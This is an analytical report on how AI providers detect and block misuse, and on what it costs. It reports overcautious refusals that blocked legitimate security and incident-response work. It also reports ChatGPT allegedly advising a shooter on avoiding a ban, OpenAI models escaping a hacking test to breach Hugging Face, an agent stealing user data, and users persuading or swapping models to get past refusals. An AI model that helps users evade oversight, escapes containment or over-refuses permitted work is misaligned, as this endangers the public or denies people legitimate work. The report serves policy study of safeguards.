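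About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* (2026). The company concluded that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral.

Lawsuits by victims, their families and others at the school allege that the investigators who read the chats judged them a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled the investigators, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denied that public relations played any part. In both accounts, people at OpenAI had read the chats and were worried by them, so the monitoring had worked and the failure was in the decision that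 followed.

On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an education assistant at the school, and finally herself.

She had meanwhile opened a second ChatGPT account. O'Leary acknowledged that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who come back had missed her.

O'Leary did not mention in the letter any help that ChatGPT had given the attacker, but later reports did. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises two investigations by the magazine Mother Jones. In September the magazine reported that ChatGPT had described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and had advised the attacker on how to avoid being flagged. In November it reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and later suggested improvements.

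MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) describes the advice on evasion as tips for avoiding another ban, so the shooter probably received it after the first ban. If the reports are accurate, the ban didn't keep her out, refusal training didn't stop the model from answering, and nobody at OpenAI noticed the new account.

Outsiders can check little of this. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to produce documents about the case, and the company is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

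Castanet reported that police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns. A message from OpenAI about gun violence might have made officers take the case much more seriously, or it might only have led to another visit.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Under the revised criteria that O'Leary described, OpenAI can refer users to the police even if they haven't mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automated flags. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, noted the company's willingness to change but said he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. OpenAI's chief executive,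 Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

O'Leary wrote on 26 February, 16 days after the attack, that OpenAI had been changing its rules on police referrals over the past several months. The company had therefore probably begun to loosen them before the attack, while the June case was still in its files. Nothing in the letter suggests that anyone applied the new criteria to old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year.

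Some critics of OpenAI don't want it to report more people to the police. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for greater openness from chatbot companies instead. A lower threshold for reporting would send the police to more people who were never going to hurt anyone, and users who knew about it might stop confiding in chatbots.

OpenAI's transparency page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026, but it does not include the number of users OpenAI itself reported for planning violence. Publishing that number would help show how well the new criteria work, because outsiders currently cannot tell how many more referrals the criteria have led to.

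### How banned users return

The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18, and nothing in the reports suggests she needed special skill to return to ChatGPT. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, says the company had the user's name, email address and IP addresses for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). An IP address identifies an internet connection and gives a rough location. If the details matched, OpenAI could in principle have linked the accounts with a simple search. It did find the second account once it had her name, which suggests it held information connecting the account to her.

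But linking accounts is easier when the company already knows whom to look for. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many people share a name, and people in the same household or school may share an internet connection. A rule strict enough to catch every banned user who returns would also lock out some of their relatives and classmates. OpenAI could reasonably apply stricter matching to the small group it has banned for violence, and O'Leary promised to prioritize the highest-risk offenders.

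Organised groups are harder to keep out. OpenAI blocks all access from China, yet the operators of the two influence campaigns had clusters of accounts. One of their work reports, about Facebook, recommended setting up backup accounts, so they evidently expected to lose some. They also tried to harass a dissident whom, according to an earlier OpenAI report, someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had targeted too. OpenAI doesn't say that the same people were behind both efforts, but banning one operator doesn't stop colleagues with similar instructions.

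In February 2026 Anthropic also reported fraudulent accounts on a mass scale. Anyone who can open accounts in bulk loses little when the provider closes one, so the provider has to recognise the whole group to have much effect.

Neither company's reports show how long a ban usually keeps someone away. A count of banned users whom a provider recognised when they returned would be a start, but it would miss anyone who returned unnoticed.

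Banning an account can also make the provider lose sight of the person. While the attacker used her first account, OpenAI could read what she wrote and had a reason to look. She learned from the ban that somebody had noticed. When she came back, she reportedly asked for advice on avoiding another ban, and OpenAI was no longer watching her. For users who seem likely to hurt someone, a ban alone may therefore be worse than either reporting them to the police or continuing to monitor them closely, although a company that kept serving such a person would take on a risk.

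## What do the safeguards cost honest users?

The safeguards hardly affect most honest users. One of Anthropic's recent classifiers refused about one query in 2,000 in a month of real traffic. But people whose ordinary work looks like misuse get more refusals, and can find a model close to useless for part of that work. Those who work in computer security can apply for looser safeguards, but they have to prove who they are, wait for approval and, in most cases, let the provider keep their data.

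### Why most alarms are false

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100 million conversations are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would flag 950 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so less than 1 percent of its flags would be right.

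A second check that keeps 90 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones would leave 855 malicious conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones flagged, so 46 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But the two checks together would miss 145 malicious conversations, up from 50 with the first classifier alone.

The second check's task is harder than you would expect from its 1 percent figure. The only harmless conversations it receives are those the first classifier wrongly flagged as dangerous, and whatever caused that error may well cause the same error in the second check.

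The result also depends heavily on how common misuse is, which no provider knows. With 100,000 malicious conversations instead of 1,000, nearly half of the first classifier's flags would be right.

Whether 46 percent is good enough depends on what the provider does next. It may be enough for blocking a reply, because the two checks together would interrupt one harmless conversation in 100,000, and the user could rephrase the question or get an answer from a weaker model.

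Human review is more expensive. If a reviewer needs five minutes per conversation, reading every conversation the first classifier flags would take more than 8,000 hours, while reading only those still flagged after the second check would take about 155. A few people could handle the second workload.

46 percent is far too low for reports to the police. Automatic reporting would give the police the names of about 1,000 innocent users, along with many malicious ones who pose no immediate danger. Even if human reviewers caught 95 percent of these mistakes, about 50 innocent people would still be reported. This is a good reason for OpenAI to investigate further before it calls the police, although the Tumbler Ridge case shows that a cautious threshold can also do harm.

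### What current classifiers block and what they cost to run

Anthropic has published figures for its classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested the original version on 5,000 conversations from Claude's website and found that it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 more refusals, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The classifiers also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

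Cunningham and colleagues compared four later versions:

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, both using language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the last version comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the classifier scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the scores.

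Most of the fall from 0.38 percent had already happened by the first row of this table, so the newer designs account for less of it than a simple before-and-after comparison suggests. The refusal rate also depends largely on how high the developer decides a classifier's score must be before the system refuses. For most of these tests, Anthropic set that threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

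The newer designs made a much bigger difference to compute use. In the first two-stage version, the lighter classifier accounted for about 77 percent of the compute because it had to process all traffic. Replacing it with a probe, which reuses computation the model has already done, removed most of that. The probe passed 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99 percent of those exchanges.

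The 3.5 in the table is relative to an earlier classifier system, not to the cost of running Claude. If that earlier system was about as expensive as the original, the newest one adds less than 1 percent to the cost of running the model. This estimate is rough because the systems guarded different models.

These refusal rates include correct refusals, so they are not strictly false-positive rates, but the difference is small if misuse is as rare as in the example. If a system refuses 0.05 percent of 100 million queries, it refuses 50,000. If only 1,000 of the 100 million queries are malicious, at least 98 percent of those refusals are mistakes.

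An average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask Claude about pathogens or toxic chemicals. If chemists and biologists sent 1 percent of queries and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05 percent would be 5 percent for them. Cunningham and colleagues found some sign of this problem, since the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did.

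### Why security work is the hardest case

A developer can forbid instructions for making nerve agents without inconveniencing many people, because hardly anybody has a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot for them. Restrictions on hacking affect more honest users. A company may pay a tester to try to break into its website, and the tester needs the same code as a criminal hacker would. The difference is that the tester has the owner's permission, which doesn't appear in the code.

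Defenders also need attack code to finish ordinary repairs. They can check a fix by attacking again, and they usually have to prove that a vulnerability is real when they report it to another company. OpenAI used a specialised model to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A criminal would have wanted the same finding, because together the flaws could corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix.

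A model can ask whether the user has permission, but the answer is weak evidence. In the logs that Talos studied, attackers often got help after briefly claiming to have permission, and nobody checked the claim. A model that ignores such claims will help fewer attackers, but it will also refuse many defenders.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

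### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-known example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to work out what the intruder had done.

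Hugging Face wanted AI agents to turn the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events into a timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack code.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

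The disclosure didn't name the models that had refused, but Fortune says a later report from Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The wording suggests the models did some of it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

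The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking skills. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, says the models had been set to refuse fewer requests for the test. The incident therefore supports both sides of the argument, because safeguards obstructed the people cleaning up, but the damage came from models whose developer had deliberately loosened their safeguards.

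### How verified access works

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to solve the permission problem by checking the customer instead of the request. Approved customers get fewer refusals on security work, while all others remain under the standard safeguards.

The programme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. OpenAI's Daybreak has two, and OpenAI advises most security teams to start with the lower one.

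| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing power grids and similar systems | None |
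| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Incident response, malware analysis | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced testing, vulnerability research | Not stated |

Individuals who apply to Anthropic need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that Persona, an outside verification company, holds these images and that Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. For the Red Team tier, they also need evidence of their work. A small testing firm with no recognised accreditation, for example, must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the Specialized tier.

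OpenAI also checks the government ID of individual applicants, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants need a paid plan and a physical security key, a device that proves the account holder is the one signing in. The key makes it harder for a criminal to steal an approved account.

Anthropic retains data from everyone in its programme so that it can watch for misuse. The only exception is for organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without retention. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak doesn't include zero data retention, which requires a separate arrangement.

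In July 2026 Anthropic aimed to answer applications within two business days, and by October the target was seven. By December it had fallen to two days for the lowest tier, but high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Even with a target of two business days, a company that first applied on the Saturday of a weekend break-in could have waited until Tuesday.

Some honest applicants won't qualify. In October Anthropic said it considers whether it can confirm an organisation's identity, whether a government could compel access, and whether the work is mainly for military, intelligence or police customers. Security firms also need separate approval before they can use the programme for clients, which matters to small businesses without their own security staff.

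### What approval changes

OpenAI measured how often its models complete advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue, which removes the outer safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent.

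The model refused nearly all of these requests by itself, so the outer safeguards evidently made little difference. Refusals by the model are hard to lift for selected customers. A provider can switch off a classifier for one account, but OpenAI trained another version of the model to change what it refuses. The test covered the most dangerous kinds of security work, so the 2.0 percent doesn't show that Blue is useless for reading malware or investigating a break-in.

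Approval for Blue also has less effect on newer models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Self-employed researchers normally can't apply for Red, so they get the standard refusals on Astra.

### Complaints

The angriest complaints come from people who think they shouldn't have to apply for approval. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting for approval, sending his ID and giving up any exemption from data retention, though Anthropic's actual retention rule is slightly less strict than he describes. He then used open-weight models such as GLM 5.3, hosted in the EU, to prove that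 the flaw was real and confirm that the fix had worked.

Others had been approved and then lost access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had been in the programme since April needed a new account to meet the stricter security rules. He passed the identity check, but OpenAI still told him it couldn't verify him or that his account was ineligible. A user in another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), reported losing access overnight in August while using the model.

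OpenAI has since apologised for a fault in its verification process. When it corrected the fault, it removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. An honest user who fails verification therefore has little recourse, though a few forum posts don't show how common such failures are.

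The companies justify these conditions by arguing that a model with weaker safeguards is more dangerous if malicious people use it. OpenAI adds that such a model may also do harm without being asked to, and the attack on Hugging Face makes that concern hard to dismiss.

### Misuse of verified access

Verification confirms who a customer is, but an employee of a respectable firm can still attack a system without permission, and a thief can take over an approved account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that the extra checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". OpenAI's contract terms require most customers to cover the company's costs if someone breaks the rules using their approved credentials and a third party claims damages.

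These terms show that OpenAI takes the risk seriously, but they give little indication of how often approved users misuse their access. The number of approved accounts each company has suspended, and why, would be much better evidence. Approved users should at least be easier to trace than ordinary ones, because the provider has checked their identity and, in Anthropic's programme, usually keeps their conversations.

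### Do safeguards handicap defenders?

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) argues that safeguards now favour the attacker. Most security teams can't afford to build and run a leading model, so they rent one from a company whose safeguards block part of their work. When the model refuses a request, an analyst has to do the job by hand, perhaps in the middle of an attack. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks the refusals were once worth accepting because the rented models were much better, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning.

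Bianco is right that refusals take up defenders' time, especially when they have little to spare. But he overstates the difference between defenders and attackers when he writes that the attacker loses nothing. Talos, which published his article on its blog, studied criminals' logs and found a beginner whom refusals also slowed down.

Defenders can also use the models that attackers use. Hugging Face and ./techtipsy both did, and Bianco recommends keeping such a model as a fallback. The handicap is therefore largest for teams that haven't prepared one. Lee gives other companies the same advice: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Hugging Face was unusually well placed to improvise because it works with open-weight models every day.

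That advice works less well for a small business without the hardware or staff to run a large model. It can rent an open-weight model from a host, as the engineer did, but then it has to trust the host with its code and perhaps its passwords. It also loses whatever advantage the best closed models still have. Bianco suggests that security teams record how often their models refuse. If they also recorded how much time those refusals took up, they could work out whether a second model would be worth the trouble.

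## Do blocked users move to other models?

Some blocked users move to other models, but many of the misusers described in recent reports stayed with closed models or kept coming back to them. Nobody has measured what share of blocked users move, and a provider can't easily tell a user who has switched to another model from one who has given up.

The term for such a move is substitution, and the more easily blocked users can make it, the less a closed model's safeguards matter.

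### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help with a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user was linked to Chinese law enforcement and proposed six lines of attack, including fake complaints from foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger over American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped replying.

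At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead despite the refusal. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia. The user claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

But the user exposed the campaign by returning with a status report. The report included the campaign's hashtags, one of which was rare enough for OpenAI to trace. OpenAI found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, an online community for artists. One of the X accounts had insulted a Chinese dissident and a human-rights group in January, which linked the campaign to older harassment. In other reports, the user described more than 100 tactics and claimed that 300 people were working on such operations in one province. OpenAI could have learned very little of this from the refused request alone,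 and it might never have seen the status report if it had closed the account in mid-October.

So ChatGPT had edited reports on a campaign it had refused to plan. The safeguard was inconsistent, but the editing probably helped the operators much less than the information helped OpenAI.

It is less clear that the user moved to another model. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* reports that the campaign likely used Chinese models on the operators' own machines. OpenAI's report concludes only that the campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this. One Pixiv account labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models, so somebody probably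 used another AI tool for the pictures. The planning may not have needed AI, because the user had a six-part outline before asking ChatGPT and an organisation with hundreds of staff could have worked out the rest.

The campaign also attracted hardly any attention. By late November, no video that OpenAI found on the campaign's YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably wasn't the reason, because the unit's other work did badly too. The user recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. Social media companies probably did more than ChatGPT to limit the campaign. By the user's count, they removed almost 200 of its accounts in the first few days.

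In November, accounts began posting a second version of the hashtag, with the same meaning but in more idiomatic Japanese. This is one small hint that the operators would have benefited from better help.

### An attacker who changed models

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* gives a clearer example of substitution, taken from criminals' prompt logs. A Spanish-speaking attacker wanted to find weaknesses in small cryptocurrency apps that run inside Telegram. When the model he was using resisted, he spent a lot of time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly.

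Later he let an AI agent work through a list of targets by itself. In at least one case, the agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

The evidence in this case documents the refusal, the switch to another model and the damage. The refusal delayed the attacker only once, because after the switch he no longer needed to argue for each task. Switching may have been unusually easy for him because he had built his operation around an agent with its own stored instructions and memory, a set-up in which the model can be replaced. Talos named neither model, so it isn't clear whether he gave up any capability by switching.

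The model also kept refusing the beginner who wanted to flood websites with traffic, but Talos doesn't report that he changed models. He kept arguing with the one that had built his tool. Perhaps he didn't know about the alternatives or had no machine that could run them. He may also have thought it easier to persuade a model that already had his project in its context than to start again.

Talos has also observed growing criminal use of uncensored models, jailbroken models and models designed for crime, according to Zawya's *Cybercriminals increasingly exploit AI and language models to enhance attacks*. The Spanish-speaking attacker is therefore unlikely to be an isolated case, although growth alone doesn't show how common such use is.

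### Users who stay or come back

Many blocked users first try asking for something slightly different. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and in several of them the user kept using Claude after it refused a request. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic wanted to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he attributed the material to anonymous sources instead. The builder of a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia negotiated milder wording. In China, a user linked to a municipal security service asked again after a refusal and obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to "control".

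Users who lose an account, or expect to, can keep using the same model through another account. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news for rural voters. Others used stolen API keys, which let a program use somebody's paid account. A French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

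People also buy and sell access to models. A group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly passed requests to a different model and stole customers' login details. Some of the customers were probably looking for a discount, so the trade is weak evidence of demand from people Anthropic had banned.

Unlike requests to a stripped model, requests made through a new account or a stolen key still go through the provider's classifiers, and its staff can still investigate them. A stolen key makes detection harder, because the requests appear to come from the legitimate customer.

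Moving to another company doesn't always hide a user either. OpenAI told Anthropic about activity by banned users who had returned to OpenAI's service. The tip led Anthropic to a person in Kenya who was using Claude to write political posts in batches of 50 and make them look like ordinary people's spontaneous opinions. Anthropic doesn't say whether this person came to Claude because of a ban at OpenAI. But the companies could compare what they knew, which they couldn't have done if the person had been running a model at home.

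These cases all share a bias, because Anthropic can describe only the people who stayed with Claude or came back to it. If someone left at the first refusal and downloaded a model with its safeguards removed, Anthropic's records would look the same as if they had given up. The cases therefore can't show whether staying is more common than leaving, even though it is common among the users Anthropic caught.

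Some users need a closed model for only part of the job. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design and program a surveillance platform meant to cover about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban interrupted this development work, but the surveillance could continue because the platform ran on local models. OpenAI notes that people can also divide their work among several models.

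### How many stripped models there are

Blocked users who do want to switch have many models to choose from. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face has more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Models altered in other ways would add to that total.

The growth largely reflects how easy the alteration has become. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it used to take a senior data scientist. The Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, as it reported in *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times). The developer of the software it used said that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with the tool since its release the year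 before, and that users had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

The number of models is a poor guide to how much choice a misuser has. Many of the 6,000 are probably versions of the same few originals, made by different hobbyists or in different sizes. One good model with its safeguards removed would be enough for most purposes, so the growth from 600 to 6,000 may have made less difference to a determined misuser than it seems. The speed of removal matters more, because a new model can lose its safeguards within hours of its release.

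The 13 million downloads are even harder to interpret. The figure comes from the software's author, who has an interest in showing that it is popular. One person can download a dozen models to compare them, or download the same one again for a second computer. Automated systems may also download a new copy each time they start. The count also leaves out copies that people pass directly to each other.

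It is also impossible to tell from a download what the person wanted. NPR found people on X who said they used such models to generate pornography. Schwartz mentioned catching criminals and doing security research as legitimate uses, and police may want to simulate terrorist attacks. Other users may just dislike being refused. If one in 10,000 of the 13 million downloads belonged to a different person with a serious harmful aim, there would be 1,300 such people, but at one in a million there would be 13. Both rates are guesses, and the download figures give no reason to prefer either.

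The altered models probably still account for a small share of open-weight model use, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million downloads a month.

Evidence about actual misusers is anecdotal. On a cybercrime forum, someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended the same software for stripping safeguards from models. In a chat room that supported Islamic State, a person claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building in the United States. The forum exchange doesn't show whether the first user took the advice, and the chat-room claim could be a boast. Still, these conversations suggest that people who might misuse stripped models know about them, which is necessary for substitution on any scale.

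### Free access to strangers' machines

A blocked user without a powerful computer may be able to use an open-weight model on someone else's. Ollama, a program that lets people run these models themselves, normally accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but the owner can open it to the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for 293 days and found Ollama open on 175,108 machines in 130 countries.

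Most of these machines were unreliable, and more than a third appeared in only one observation. About 23,000 machines, or 13 percent of the total, accounted for nearly 76 percent of all observations. Roughly 5,000 of them were highly capable and had an average uptime of 87 percent. An outsider who found one of these could send it requests without an account or a company checking the conversation, while the owner paid for the electricity.

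At least 201 machines, only about one in 900, had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls this a lower bound because the researchers could see only some of the instructions. The count would also have missed many models whose refusals had been removed, since they don't need such instructions.

A Reuters story carried by Newsmax gives a much higher figure from the same survey. The researchers could read the instructions for about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 percent of those could enable harmful activity. If the same proportions held for machines, that would be about 3,300 machines. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. Instructions can support a scam, for example, without mentioning safeguards.

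Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use is "obviously criminal". He may well be right, but the published figures cover how the owners had set up their machines, not what anyone asked the models to do. The survey shows that a blocked user could switch to another model for free, but not how often this happens or whether any user had switched after a refusal from ChatGPT or Claude.

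The machines were also limited in what they could run. The most common models were moderate in size, and most were compressed to fit on ordinary hardware. These models may be adequate for writing spam, but someone who had relied on a leading closed model to break into networks would probably find them less capable.

### Why the hackers in the logs used closed models

The hackers whom Talos studied used "mostly closed AI models", according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, which is surprising given how many alternatives are available. Part of the explanation is that the logs come mainly from programs such as Claude Code, which their makers built around their own closed models. A hacker who used only a stripped model in another program would be much less likely to appear in the logs.

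The sample can't be the whole explanation, because the people in it chose closed models for criminal work. The open models may have been worse at the task, or the closed models' safeguards may have been too weak to give anyone a reason to leave.

Talos's findings fit the second explanation well. Most of the hackers got help after a short, unverified assurance, so they had little reason to move. The Spanish-speaking attacker moved after the model had resisted his requests for some time. But one man's decision is weak evidence, and the beginner stayed despite many refusals. Still, weak safeguards would be enough to explain most of the logs even if open models had been just as good.

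Anthropic describes criminals going to considerable trouble to steal access to Claude, even though thousands of open models were available for free, some of them on strangers' machines. These thefts are easier to explain if closed models were better than open ones. Anthropic points out that a thief can also sell a stolen key, use it to run attacks at the victim's expense and hide behind the victim's name. But an open model on a stranger's machine would have given the thief free computing and some cover too.

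Better evidence comes from a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He tried more than a dozen routes to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. He probably expected that model to do something the available ones couldn't, or he wouldn't have tried so hard to reach it.

Another possible explanation is that closed models are more convenient, which probably matters to criminals as much as to anyone else. Claude Code and Codex come as finished products, whereas someone running a large open model has to choose one, find suitable hardware and connect it to the right tools.

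Hackers probably stay with closed models partly because the safeguards are weak and partly because the models are better. Where weak safeguards are the reason, strengthening them will push more hackers towards open models. Hackers who stay for the better models will have to choose between working harder to get around the safeguards and using a worse open model, at least until open models catch up. Either way, the small number of documented moves today is a poor guide to what would happen if closed models became much harder to misuse.

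Anthropic reported misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found none on the more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models, except for one case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). Misusers may have chosen a weaker Anthropic model to avoid the stronger safeguards. But Fable was available for only the last part of the period the report covers, so they may simply have kept using the models they already knew.

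Talos could test these explanations with the logs it already has. For each refusal, its researchers could record whether the user asked again, gave up the task or switched models, and how long the user took to decide. If users who met firmer refusals switched more often, weak safeguards would better explain why others stayed. The result would apply only to careless criminals, but it would be the first real estimate of a substitution rate.

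### What happens when other crimes are blocked

Criminologists have studied a similar question for decades. When police or property owners make a crime harder to commit in one place, offenders may go somewhere else, choose another target or change their methods. Criminologists call this displacement, and many people used to assume it was inevitable.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce the opportunities for a particular crime, for example with better locks or lighting. The evaluations contained 574 observations that could show whether crime had moved. They found displacement in 26 percent of these observations and a "diffusion of benefit" in 27 percent, meaning that crime also fell where nobody had taken new measures.

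The 26 percent measures how often evaluations found any displacement, not the share of blocked crimes that moved. If new locks prevented 100 burglaries on one street and 20 of them happened on the next street instead, the evaluation would count as showing displacement, even though the locks had prevented 80 burglaries overall. Guerette and Bowers found that when crime did move, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

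The percentages are also only a general guide, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, as they are based on two reviewers' independent judgments of whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, reviewed police operations in small areas and concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable" and that a spread of benefits was more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covered 43 studies of measures in larger areas and found that displacement was not common there either.

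These results are a good reason to doubt that blocked users will always go elsewhere. People were equally confident in saying this about burglars and thieves, and they were mostly wrong. Many offenders presumably take an opportunity because it is in front of them and don't look hard for another. The curious users and opportunists who try a chatbot once are probably similar, and most of them may never learn how to run a model with its safeguards removed.

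### Where the comparison with crime fails

Switching models is much easier for a blocked AI user than switching streets is for a burglar. A burglar who avoids a well-lit street has to find another one, learn who lives there and risk being noticed. An AI user can download another model and ask it the same question in the same words. This takes some patience and suitable hardware, or access to somebody else's machine, but these are small obstacles for someone who was already planning to break into computer networks.

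A blocked user's alternative is also less protected than a burglar's. A burglar who moves to the next street usually still faces locks and neighbours, and the police can pay that street more attention if burglaries rise. Once a user has downloaded a model stripped of its safeguards, nobody can add protection to it.

Diffusion of benefit may be weaker too. Offenders often don't know exactly how far a new measure extends, so some also avoid places it doesn't cover. Similarly, someone OpenAI has banned might assume that every AI company will recognise them, and OpenAI's tip to Anthropic suggests that they may be partly right. But this gives them no reason to avoid a model that runs offline on their own computer.

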